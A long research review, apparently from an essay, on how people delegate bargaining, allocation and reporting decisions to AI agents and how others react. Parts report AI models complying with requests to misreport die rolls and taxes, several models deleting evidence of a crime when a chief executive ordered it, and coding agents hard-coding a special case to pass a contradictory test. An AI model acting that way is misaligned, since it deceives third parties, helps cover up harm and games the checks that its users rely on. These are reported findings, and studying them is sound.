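The tax study did find a small difference between instructions to machines and to humans. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. On average, they intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%. For someone who earned $10, that is about 7 cents less for the Red Cross. Readers who didn't know which agent an instruction was for saw no difference in honesty. The result comes from 695 people, after Köbis and colleagues excluded 257 others for unusable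 instructions. Most of those excluded had misunderstood the task and, for example, asked the agent to change the tax rate.

After trying all three methods, 74% of participants in both studies said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The 74% isn't comparable with the 50% who delegated in the earlier study, since these participants were stating a preference among three options right after having to write instructions. Still, it weakens the argument that people are eager to have a machine cheat for them.

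### Machines were more willing to cheat

GPT-4 followed dishonest instructions much more often than humans did. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to other participants, who earned a bonus for reporting what the writer had wanted. Humans and GPT-4 both nearly always followed honest instructions. When the writer wanted full cheating, humans complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% in the die-roll task, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax task, the rates were 26% and 61%. The gap remained when the instructions were swapped so that each kind of agent received those meant for the other.

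In a further test of the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Köbis and colleagues then added warnings, any of which made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models mostly continued to cheat unless the user's own message ended with a sentence forbidding them to misreport die rolls, which a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add.

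Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are out of date. Two newer tests suggest that compliance varies greatly between models, though neither repeats the die-roll task.

In January 2026, Rivasseau tested whether 16 models would delete evidence of a crime when told to (*I must delete the evidence*, 2026). Each model monitored messages at a fictional bank and was instructed to protect profits and obey the chief executive. An employee found evidence of fraud, went to meet the chief executive, and then sent a message asking for help because they were hurt and trapped in the basement. The chief executive told the model to delete the employee's messages. Over ten attempts per model, seven models deleted evidence every time and four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 always complied, while its newer GPT-5.2 always refused and tried to get help. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also a newer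 model, still complied nine times out of ten.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to cover up a violent crime all ten times, although it had complied with 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. Such a refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether a model will misreport a few cents. The models may also have recognized the scenario as a test.

The other test covers models released up to October 2026, but nobody asked them to cheat. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) gave 44 versions of six model families small programming tasks that the user would accept only if all the automatic tests passed. One of these tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass it only by breaking the rules, for example by writing a special case for that test. The agents did so in 64% of attempts. This resembles the dial more than an explicit request to cheat,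 because the user asks for a result and the agent cheats without being told to.

Later versions broke the rules less often. Within a model family, the odds of rule-breaking fell by about 71% a year, so a rate of 64% would fall to roughly 34% a year later. The model version explained 44% of the variation in rule-breaking, while the task and the pressure on the agent together explained 5%. Anyone who needs a compliance rate should therefore measure it on the version people will use, because an average across models or a figure for last year's model could be badly wrong.

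### Dividing money breaks no rule

The form of instruction probably matters less for dividing money than it did for cheating, because a dictator who keeps $9 out of $10 hasn't lied or broken any rule, while someone who reports a die roll of 2 as a 6 has lied. Nearly everyone was honest when they reported their own rolls, so a convenient interface could lead almost the whole sample to cheat. But many dictators already keep most of the money when they decide alone, so an agent can't make them much more selfish.

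The form of instruction may still matter, because people who would feel bad about keeping $9 may be glad not to have to ask for it outright. Tontrup and Sprigman designed their dictator game to test a related idea, that people involve ChatGPT to offload some of the responsibility for a selfish split. A vague instruction is also easier to defend when it concerns a bonus than when it concerns dice. When the task is to report a die roll, "maximize profit" has only one meaning, and it is dishonest, but "reward whoever matters most" has several respectable meanings when the task is to award a bonus. A manager who gives that instruction hoping it will favor a friend can believe, or at least claim, that they were sincerely trying to be fair.

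Onlookers may disapprove of a split even if no rule forbids it. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, 1,153 people in the UK rated splits of £10 as less socially appropriate when a language model had made them on someone's behalf than when a person had, although the most common response was the same in both cases.

The gap in compliance between human and machine agents should also shrink. The human agents who refused to cheat gave up money to avoid lying, and nobody has to lie to keep most of a shared sum. In Hamman and colleagues' dictator games, the people whom principals hired often gave recipients close to nothing, so a machine could hardly comply much more.

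All of this is inferred from cheating experiments. Testing it would take a dictator game in which people can decide alone or delegate, and in which some delegate by writing exact amounts, some by choosing examples and some by setting a dial. The closest allocation experiments vary something other than the form of instruction.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), dictators taught an algorithm by example. They made 30 choices between two ways of splitting money with another participant, and the algorithm used those choices to predict and carry out a 31st. Dictators didn't become fairer when told that their choices would also train the algorithm to decide for a future pair, or when given a share of the future dictator's earnings. They became fairer only when there was a 50% chance that their share would come from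 the future receiver's earnings instead. So people may not set a fairer example just because an agent will copy it, unless they could end up as receivers themselves. But everyone in this experiment taught the algorithm in the same way, and nobody could opt out.

*AI as an Agent*, a registered study design, varies how far an AI's objective favors the dictator or the receiver and measures how the AI's decisions change. This is relevant to how much discretion instructions leave the agent, but the study doesn't measure which objective people would choose.

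People can also get what they want by picking an agent that already behaves that way. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a simulation of the collective-risk dilemma in which choosing a ready-made agent was the most beneficial option in the long run. That model concerns payoffs, and people may pick agents for less public-spirited reasons. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose among human and machine agents after seeing how each had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A manager could similarly try to steer the bonus to the friend by choosing an agent that has favored people like the friend, and then telling it only to be fair.

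## Weighing control against results when an agent bargains

A manager who is bargaining can decide each move as it comes or instruct an agent in advance how to respond. The results may differ even if the agent follows those instructions exactly.

In an ultimatum game over $10, a responder who cares only about money accepts an offer of $2, because refusing would leave them with nothing. A selfish proposer who expects this offers $2 or less. Suppose instead that the responder uses an agent that refuses anything below $4, and the responder can't change its instructions. A selfish proposer who knows this offers $4, so the responder earns more by giving up the freedom to accept $2. Economists call a binding choice like this a *commitment*. If the proposer doesn't know about the instructions and offers $2, the agent refuses and both players get nothing.

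A commitment can also protect principals from their own reactions. Someone who sets a policy the day before a negotiation decides before the other side can tempt, insult or exhaust them. This can work even if the other side never hears of the policy.

### Fairer offers, fewer agreements

In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) compared people who instructed a computer agent beforehand with people who bargained directly. Participants played online for tickets in a lottery with a $30 prize. In one experiment, 197 proposers had 20 tickets to divide. Those who instructed an agent offered an average of 7.2 tickets, compared with 6.4 for those who played directly. In another, 198 responders faced an offer of only 2 or 3 tickets. Those who had told an agent how to answer every possible offer accepted it 39% of the time,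 compared with 62% for direct players. These averages combine the ultimatum game with a variant in which only the responder loses tickets after a refusal.

De Melo and colleagues count both results as greater fairness, since people in these games usually consider an even split fair and refuse lopsided offers. But only the fairer proposers left their counterparts better off. The responders gave up 2 or 3 tickets by refusing, and because the offers were scripted, refusing couldn't get them a better one.

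The agent may not have mattered. De Melo and colleagues asked some of 300 new participants to fill in the same list of answers in advance, without mentioning an agent. These participants accepted 46% of the unfair offers, almost the same as people who instructed an agent (45%) and fewer than people who answered on the spot (60%). De Melo and colleagues suggest that having to consider every possible offer makes people look for a consistent rule, which they take from social norms. This explains the responders better than the proposers, who entered a single number whether or not they had an agent. The difference between proposers with and without an agent was also only just statistically significant.

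An AI agent may therefore make people fairer only if they have to decide in advance how it should treat each offer. They don't do this when they just type "get me a good deal", which leaves open how to respond to a poor offer, or when the agent checks back before every move, which lets them decide on the spot.

Sticking to a policy can also lead to worse results. In the last experiment, 96 participants played a seller negotiating the price, warranty and financing of a batch of phones. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to them, but the counterpart followed a script that never offered more than about a fifth of that. Participants who bargained directly lowered their demands by 266 points on average, while agents that followed their principals' answers to example offers lowered theirs by only 80. The agents reached an agreement 23% of the time, compared with 44% for direct bargainers,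 and anyone without an agreement earned no lottery tickets. Firmness might have helped the agents against a counterpart that was able to give way.

The same three researchers found a similar effect in a setting where everyone gains from cooperation. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, which reports experiments with 1,225 participants, people cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous vehicle than when they drove themselves. The researchers attribute this to short-term selfish rewards being less prominent when people program a machine. They had expected AI representatives to make people more selfish, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

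Planning ahead doesn't always improve people's behavior. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants who decided everything beforehand by writing explicit rules were less honest than those who reported each roll themselves. Perhaps planning helps when the temptation arises during play, such as an urge to retaliate, but not when people are already tempted as they write the rules. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. The effect may also change with practice. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people who interact with an artificial agent may change which negotiating tactics they endorse, often dramatically.

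### When nobody can change course

In the collective-risk dilemma, players who intend to pay their share may stop when they see others holding back. They can't do this if they have handed the game to an agent they can't withdraw. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, tested whether delegating in this way helps. Participants, mostly students, played the usual ten-round game in groups of six, with 40 units of money each, a group target of 120 and a 90% risk of losing what they had left if the group fell short.

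Some participants picked one of five ready-made agents. Three of these paid a fixed amount in every round: 0, 2 or 4 units. The fourth paid only if the other players had paid 10 units or less in the previous round, and the fifth only if they had paid 10 or more. Other participants configured an agent by setting its first payment, a threshold, and how much it should pay when the others' total was above, at or below that threshold.

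| Who made the payments | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| The participants themselves | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Agents the participants configured | 8 | 87.5% |

In total, 20 of the 23 delegating groups succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 that played directly. If delegating made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The direct players also came from an earlier experiment. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the study, reports that the pandemic prevented further sessions with configured agents.

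More participants chose the agent that always paid 4 or the one that paid when others did than a model based on the direct players predicted, and fewer chose the one that never paid. According to the preprint, most said they wanted to maximize the group's chance of success rather than their own earnings.

Payoffs varied more among people who delegated. This can happen even when a group succeeds. Suppose two agents always pay 4 units, two always pay 2 and two never pay. Together they put in 12 units a round and reach the target of 120 in the last round. The people whose agents paid 4 end with nothing, those whose agents paid 2 keep 20 each, and those whose agents paid nothing keep 40 each. If they had played for themselves, the two who paid most would have seen this coming and could have cut their payments, though the group might then have failed.

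Most participants in both delegation conditions said they would rather make the payments themselves if they played again. More were willing to delegate again if they had configured their own agent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues see this as a preference for keeping control, but participants had seen only their own game, so they couldn't know that delegating groups succeeded more often. Some may also have been unhappy with how much their agent had paid.

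A larger follow-up was less favorable to delegation. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people into groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 units and a 50% risk of losing everything if it fell short. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4 in each round, 91% of the groups that played directly reached the target, compared with about half of those that programmed agents. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, the success rates didn't differ significantly.

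The delegating groups failed because their totals varied much more from group to group, not because their members were selfish. Their agents made payments in more rounds than direct players did. People who play directly can check the pot in the ninth round and pay exactly what is missing, while an agent keeps following its program. If the totals scatter evenly around the target, about half of the groups fall short and most of the others pay more than they need to. In the first game with three payment options, delegating groups paid 92 units on average, 12 more than they needed.

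Everyone then played an unexpected second game, for which delegators could reprogram their agents. Delegators in groups that had failed raised their contributions much more than those in groups that had succeeded. Among groups that played directly, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded. Only seven of these groups had failed, so the contrast is tentative. It still suggests a useful compromise, in which principals can revise an agent's instructions between games but not during them. That would let them correct its mistakes while keeping them from acting on momentary anger.

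### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

Unlike the participants in those experiments, the 243 people in *Choose Your Agent* chose on each turn of a bargaining game whether to use an agent. They played in groups of three, trading colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, a random draw decided which of them made the trade.

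Some proposals are better than others, as an invented trade shows. Ann values each red chip at 20 cents and each green chip at 60, while Ben values red at 50 and green at 30. If Ann gives Ben three red chips for three green ones, she gains $1.20 and he gains $0.60, for a joint surplus of $1.80. If she gives seven red for three green, she gains $0.40 and he gains $2.60, which raises the joint surplus to $3.00. Earlier players of this game had favored small trades and one-for-one swaps, which look fair but miss much of the possible gain.

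Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could edit or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers didn't tell players that this AI traded better than people did, and they hid its use from counterparts, who might otherwise have treated its offers differently.

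| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Players who used it for at least one proposal | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| Share of proposals made with it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Estimated change in group surplus | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. Group surplus is the group's total gain as a share of the largest gain its chips allowed. Access to the delegate raised it by about 16% from its average of 0.537 in an earlier experiment without AI.

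Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). Simulations give another reason to suspect that the estimate is too high. Three AI agents playing one another achieved a surplus of 0.595, while groups with access to the delegate achieved about 0.62, even though they used it for only half of their proposals. The difference is at least as likely to be due to luck as to people and agents complementing each other.

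### Did people spoil good advice?

The researchers think people filtered out much of the AI's benefit when they had the chance. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% of players changed a proposal after hearing from the coach. When the coach commented on a decision to accept or decline an offer, players kept their decision 96% of the time. The delegate's proposals reached the other players unedited.

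The trades themselves suggest that editing did little of the damage:

| Average joint surplus per accepted trade | Adviser games | Coach games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed with AI help | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Proposed without AI help | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

Trades proposed with the adviser's help, even after people edited them, were almost as good as the delegate's, and there were about as many of them (158 and 160). Multiplying the averages by the number of trades shows that about 88% of the delegate games' advantage over the adviser games came from trades people proposed without help. Players ignoring the AI altogether can't explain this, since they asked the adviser for proposals more often than they used the delegate.

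People's own proposals were better when a delegate was available, but the reason is unclear. The researchers suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved trading for everyone. Players may also have delegated when they had no good idea and made their own proposals when they saw a profitable trade. A third possibility is time pressure, because the AI took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left users of the adviser or coach less time to think about its suggestions.

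People who had access to the delegate but never used it for a proposal earned an average surplus of 0.218, which is 21.6% more than the 0.179 that individuals earned in the experiment without AI. If the delegates caused this, they benefited their counterparts instead of exploiting them. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054) before any correction, and these players had chosen not to use the delegate, so they may simply have been good traders. Non-users in the adviser games earned slightly less than the players without AI, even though the adviser helped to produce nearly as many good trades. The researchers warn against reading the 21.6% as purely an effect of the delegates.

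The evidence that delegating benefited the person who did it is weaker still. Access to the delegate raised individual surplus by 0.028 on average, which wasn't quite significant either (p = 0.067). To estimate the gain for those who used it, the researchers divided this by the share of people who did:

$$\frac{0.028}{0.646} = 0.043$$

That calculation attributes the entire gain to users, as if non-users had gained nothing from the delegate. But non-users earned more than users, whose surplus averaged 0.201, only 0.022 above the level without AI. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.043 combines the benefit of delegating with the benefit of having counterparts who delegate.

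Preferring the adviser therefore seems less costly than the gap in group surplus suggests. Bonuses averaged $4.50, so an individual gain of 0.028 was probably worth well under a dollar. Players also had no evidence that the AI was good, and the adviser let them inspect each move before making it. The rest of the group may have borne much of the cost of keeping control, which would give an individual little reason to change.

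### Strong and weak agents in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents did all the bargaining. In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. Agents then advertised the goods in the company's messaging system, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. One employee received the same snowboard they already owned.

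Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, but only one run determined who got what. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus made about two more deals on average than they did with Haiku. Across all the runs, an item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller's agent and for $2.45 less when it was the buyer's. These are sizable differences in a market where the median price was $12. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

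Participants didn't clearly notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 unfair to the other. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus, which wasn't a significant difference. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which was which, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

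So few people took part that this is only weak evidence that they couldn't notice the difference. The 17 to 11 split is consistent with anything from about 40% to almost 80% of people preferring the stronger agent's results. An average fairness rating near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Still, someone could easily miss the disadvantage outside an experiment, because a seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle doesn't normally find out that another agent would have got $65.

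The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues and had $100 from their employer to spend. Anthropic calls the project a pilot with a self-selected group and says the market wasn't especially competitive. Everyone had agreed to use an agent, so the pilot doesn't measure how often people choose to delegate. Nobody bargained in person, so there is also no way to tell whether agents got better deals than their principals would have. 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service, but people who hadn't volunteered would probably be less keen.

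A stronger model doesn't win against every opponent. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Between two OpenAI models, the stronger one captured more of the gains. But Alibaba's top model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' top models. The strongest group of models never accepted a contract that lost money for one side, while the weakest group did so in 19.2% of negotiations.

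In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. In Liang and Xu's experiments, by contrast, how patient each agent was told to be had the largest influence on who got what. A patient bargainer can hold out for more, and a principal in a hurry can still tell an agent to act patiently. Such an instruction is a commitment, like the responder's refusal to accept less than $4. It may have worked because the agents knew how patient the other side was supposed to be, whereas telling an agent to "negotiate hard" gives the counterpart no such information.

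### Comparing what people prefer, use and gain

A company that surveyed the players in *Choose Your Agent* would find that 19% wanted a delegate for their next game. If it looked at what they had done, it would find much more delegation. In a game with the delegate, each player made three proposals and six decisions about other people's offers. They delegated 48.5% of the proposals and 26.4% of the decisions about offers, so the share of all decisions they delegated was

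$$\frac{3 \times 0.485 + 6 \times 0.264}{9} = 0.34.$$

At least 65% of players delegated something. The three percentages differ partly because people could choose the adviser instead in the survey, while in the delegate game they could only delegate or play without help. The 19% is therefore a better starting point for a product that offers every kind of help, and the 34% for one that offers only a delegate. The rates for proposals and replies should also stay separate, because someone who lets an agent make offers may still want to decide which ones to accept.

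To measure what people gain from an agent, studies need to compare people who have access to it with people who don't, preferably assigned at random. Comparing users with non-users can give the wrong answer. In the delegate games, users earned less than non-users, even though access to the delegate appears to have raised earnings on average. Studies also need to report the principal's gain separately from the counterparts' and the group's. If a stronger agent sells a bicycle for $27 more, for example, the extra $27 comes from the buyer.

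The experimenters could measure gains in the chip game because they assigned every chip a value. If the manager and a colleague negotiate over a bonus, one can still measure how much each gets, how long they take and whether they reach an agreement, but not whether the split is right.

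## Allowing for how other people react

A manager may want an AI agent to haggle with a supplier and still do it personally, because the supplier might offer less to a machine. Suppose delegating is worth $b$ to the manager, the other side's reaction would cost $c$, and there is a chance $q$ that they find out. Leaving aside everything else, the manager delegates if

$$b > q \times c.$$

If the agent saves the manager $10 worth of effort and a supplier who found out would offer $15 less, the manager delegates as long as the chance of discovery is below two-thirds. A rule that makes AI use visible raises $q$ to 1, but it deters only people for whom delegating is worth more than $qc$ and less than $c$. There may be few of them even if the disapproval is strong, so onlookers' objections to machines making moral decisions aren't enough to predict how many principals will be deterred.

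### ChatGPT as a stand-in

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) measured both the penalty and how much it deters people. Of their 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five two-player games for money, and 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In each game, an early version of ChatGPT could decide in place of one player. That player still received whatever the decision earned, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly was taking money from a person.

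Three of the games were the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game in which the sender could send 2 units or nothing. In the fourth, the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. In the fifth, a coordination game, the players earned more if they picked the same planet from a list of five.

Players without AI support made each decision twice, once in case their partner decided personally and once in case ChatGPT did:

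| | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned in the trust game (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer they would accept | 4.12 | 4.17 |

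Players had to answer for both cases, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. The gaps could be smaller among people who deal with only a machine or only a person.

In some sessions, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, and in others the partner chose. Players were not significantly less generous when the partner had chosen to delegate than when chance had decided. They seem to have reacted mainly to the machine itself, and much less to the partner avoiding a decision.

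The penalty disappeared when players couldn't tell who had decided. They behaved as they did toward a human, even though they generally expected others to use ChatGPT. They could not easily have identified ChatGPT's decisions, since the 647 raters did no better than chance at this, except in the prisoner's dilemma, where ChatGPT always cooperated and the raters were right 56% of the time. When the raters could also read the reasons given for each decision, they beat chance in four of the five games. An agent's involvement is therefore easier to hide if it submits only a decision than if it also gives reasons.

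### Disclosure made little difference to delegation

Players delegated 38% of their decisions when their partner would know about it and 41% when their partner wouldn't, so disclosure reduced delegation by only about three percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5. The type of decision mattered far more: with disclosure, players delegated 24% of their decisions in the stag hunt and 51% of those about whether to send money in the trust game.

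Both overall rates may be higher than they would be elsewhere, because players had to write a short justification if they kept a decision but not if they delegated it.

The effect may be small partly because the penalty was small. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earned 5 units if both players cooperated and 1 if only that player did. Cooperating with a partner who cooperates 56% of the time earns 3.24 units on average. If ChatGPT cooperates on the player's behalf and the partner's cooperation falls to 49%, the average is 2.96, a loss of 0.28. A player who would have defected against the same partner would have earned 5.80 on average, so delegating to ChatGPT loses them 2.56 units even before the partner reacts, about nine times the loss from the reaction.

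Players also received no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn what they lost by delegating. They were strangers who would never meet, whereas a colleague who disapproves of how a manager split a bonus has months to show it. The three-point effect of disclosure may therefore greatly understate the effect in an office.

### Making the agent more like its principal

Perhaps people would delegate more, and others would mind less, if the agent shared the preferences of the person it acts for. Before the games, Dvorak and colleagues had some players answer seven either-or questions, such as fairness or efficiency, selfishness or altruism, and chaos or boredom. ChatGPT then decided as a person with those preferences would.

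Players thought personalization worked to some extent. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated how well the AI's decisions matched those of the person it represented at 1.94 with personalization and 1.54 without. But they delegated 39% of decisions to a personalized ChatGPT and 40% to the ordinary one, and they treated other people's personalized AI no better than the ordinary one.

This is only weak evidence against personalization in general. Even the higher rating was just below the middle of the scale, and it measured how well the AI represented *other* players, while someone deciding whether to delegate cares more about how well it represents them. The players had also answered the questions before learning what the games were, and knowing that someone prefers boredom to chaos is little help in deciding how to divide 10 units for them. An agent that had learned from someone's past decisions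 might do better.

### Worse terms from a group

The penalty was larger in an experiment where people could choose whom to deal with. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 Americans bargained in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all were people. Nobody knew their own label, so the labels could affect players' earnings only through how others treated them.

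In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned about 18% less than those labeled human (£0.73 a round versus £0.88). About 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out more often. In half of the groups, the instructions said that the AI might be deciding on behalf of another player. This hardly narrowed the gap, which was £0.15 in those groups and £0.16 in groups where the AI supposedly acted for itself.

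The gap was £0.22 when two of the three players had the human label and £0.12 when two had the AI label. Godazgar and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but it suggests that the penalty for delegating may be largest when few people delegate and shrink as more do.

### Good behavior can wear the penalty down

The gap did not clearly narrow over ten rounds. But the supposed AIs were people, so playing against them could not teach their opponents anything favorable about machines.

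People can come to prefer real AI partners that behave well. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), players chose which of two candidates to trust with their money. Some candidates were people and others were GPT-4o bots, which returned far more. When icons showed which candidates were bots, players picked bots 36% of the time and humans 53% in the first two rounds, but bots 54% and humans 39% in the second half of the game. Players didn't expect the bots to return less, so expected profit doesn't explain their early bias toward humans. Without the icons, players in the ten-round games developed no preference for bots because they couldn't tell whether bots or humans were making the generous returns.

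People also cooperate more with an AI when they can talk to it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2, which they knew was an AI. They cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication and in 84% when they could chat with it before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human, though that difference was only borderline significant. Nobody played a human without chatting, so the experiment can't show whether people who can't talk to their partner cooperate less with an AI than with a human. Scientific American describes an earlier repeated game in which a bot was good at getting people to cooperate when it posed as a human, but people never overcame their distrust of it when it revealed that it was a bot.

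The AIs in these studies played for themselves, but describing the AI as a delegate had only a small effect in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment. It is therefore reasonable to expect, though not certain, that people would also learn to trust a well-behaved delegate. A principal who expects to deal with the same people repeatedly thus has less reason to worry about the initial penalty than one who bargains once.

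### What a machine may properly do for someone

People may treat a delegate differently because they hold it to different standards. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* measures these standards by asking participants to rate each possible action from very socially inappropriate (−1) to very socially appropriate (+1). Participants earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one, which gives them a reason to report what they think the social norm is rather than their own opinion.

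In the dictator game, a language model acting for someone got lower ratings than a person for eight of the eleven possible splits, including the equal one. The gap was largest when the recipient got £4 (0.21) or £5 (0.20), and negligible when the recipient got £8 or more. Adjacent points on the rating scale are 0.67 apart, so a gap of 0.2 would result if three people in ten rated the model one step lower.

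An equal split isn't selfish, yet it still received a lower rating, so some of the disapproval must concern who made the decision. A manager can't avoid that disapproval just by making sure the agent divides the money fairly.

A second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it is to refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. They considered it no more appropriate to refuse a stingy offer from a model than from a person, but more appropriate to refuse a generous offer, of 6 or more out of 10, when it came from a model. The paper's explanation is that such an offer seems unfair to the person the model represents, who would be left with the smaller share.

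When the model instead answered offers on someone's behalf, participants judged its refusals much as they judged a person's. This suggests that people will disapprove less of a principal who lets an agent turn down bad offers than of one who lets it propose a division. The principal may still be treated worse, though, since players in Dvorak and colleagues' study offered less when ChatGPT would respond.

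### Paying to punish AI users

People dealing with a machine can protect themselves by offering it less, but peers who lose nothing when someone uses a machine may also be willing to punish that person for it. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, gave 491 people in the UK 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying other people's earnings. Each of these other people had earned a £1 bonus by counting emojis in five pictures. Some had no access to AI, while others could look up a language model's answer for each picture. Every penny spent destroyed 5 pence, so destroying a whole bonus cost 20 pence and benefited nobody.

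On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the model for all five pictures. Someone without access to it lost about 10%, so complete reliance on the model cost roughly another 26 pence. The losses rose steadily with use:

| Pictures counted with AI | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use recorded by the experimenters | 9.7% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 24.6% | 29.6% | 35.8% |
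| Use reported by the worker | 11.5% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 23.8% | 28.4% | 32.3% |

The average of 36% overstates how hostile most people were. Half of the participants destroyed 20% or less, which cost them at most 4 pence.

The bonus was a reward for the tedious work of counting emojis. Someone who looked up the answers got the same £1 for almost no work, and participants who considered AI users lazy destroyed more of those users' money. The most likely motive is therefore resentment of an undeserved reward. That motive may not extend to delegated allocations. A manager who lets an agent split a bonus isn't being rewarded for effort, and the colleagues will probably care more about their shares. They might still feel that the manager is paid to make such decisions.

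Findings on evaluations at work are consistent with the emoji experiment. In four experiments with 4,439 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and motivated, and that others do. Familiarity may reduce this penalty, since Niszczota and Grützner's participants punished heavy use less severely if they regularly used language models themselves.

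### What disclosure rules would change

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one. The requirement began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists AI agents among the systems covered, if they interact directly with people. An agent that haggles with a human supplier would therefore have to be recognizable as AI. A manager who has an agent choose the split and then announces it in person probably wouldn't trigger this duty, because the colleagues never deal with the agent. The rule is therefore likely to do more to inform counterparts than affected persons.

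The best available estimate is that disclosure would lower delegation by a few percentage points among strangers with little at stake. It would probably have a larger effect on what principals get, since counterparts who had treated an unidentified agent like a human could now offer it less. Over repeated dealings, disclosure could also help good agents, as it helped Jiang and colleagues' bots.

A rule that relies on people to report their own AI use would give them a reason to lie. In the emoji experiment, workers who admitted using the model for every picture lost 32.3% of their bonus, while those who reported no use lost 11.5%. Someone who had used it for every picture could therefore keep about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus by denying it, even though participants were slightly suspicious of denials. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) likewise reports thirteen experiments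 in which people who disclosed their AI use were trusted less. People lose even more trust if they are exposed later, according to the University of Arizona, so the temptation to hide AI use depends on the chance of getting caught.

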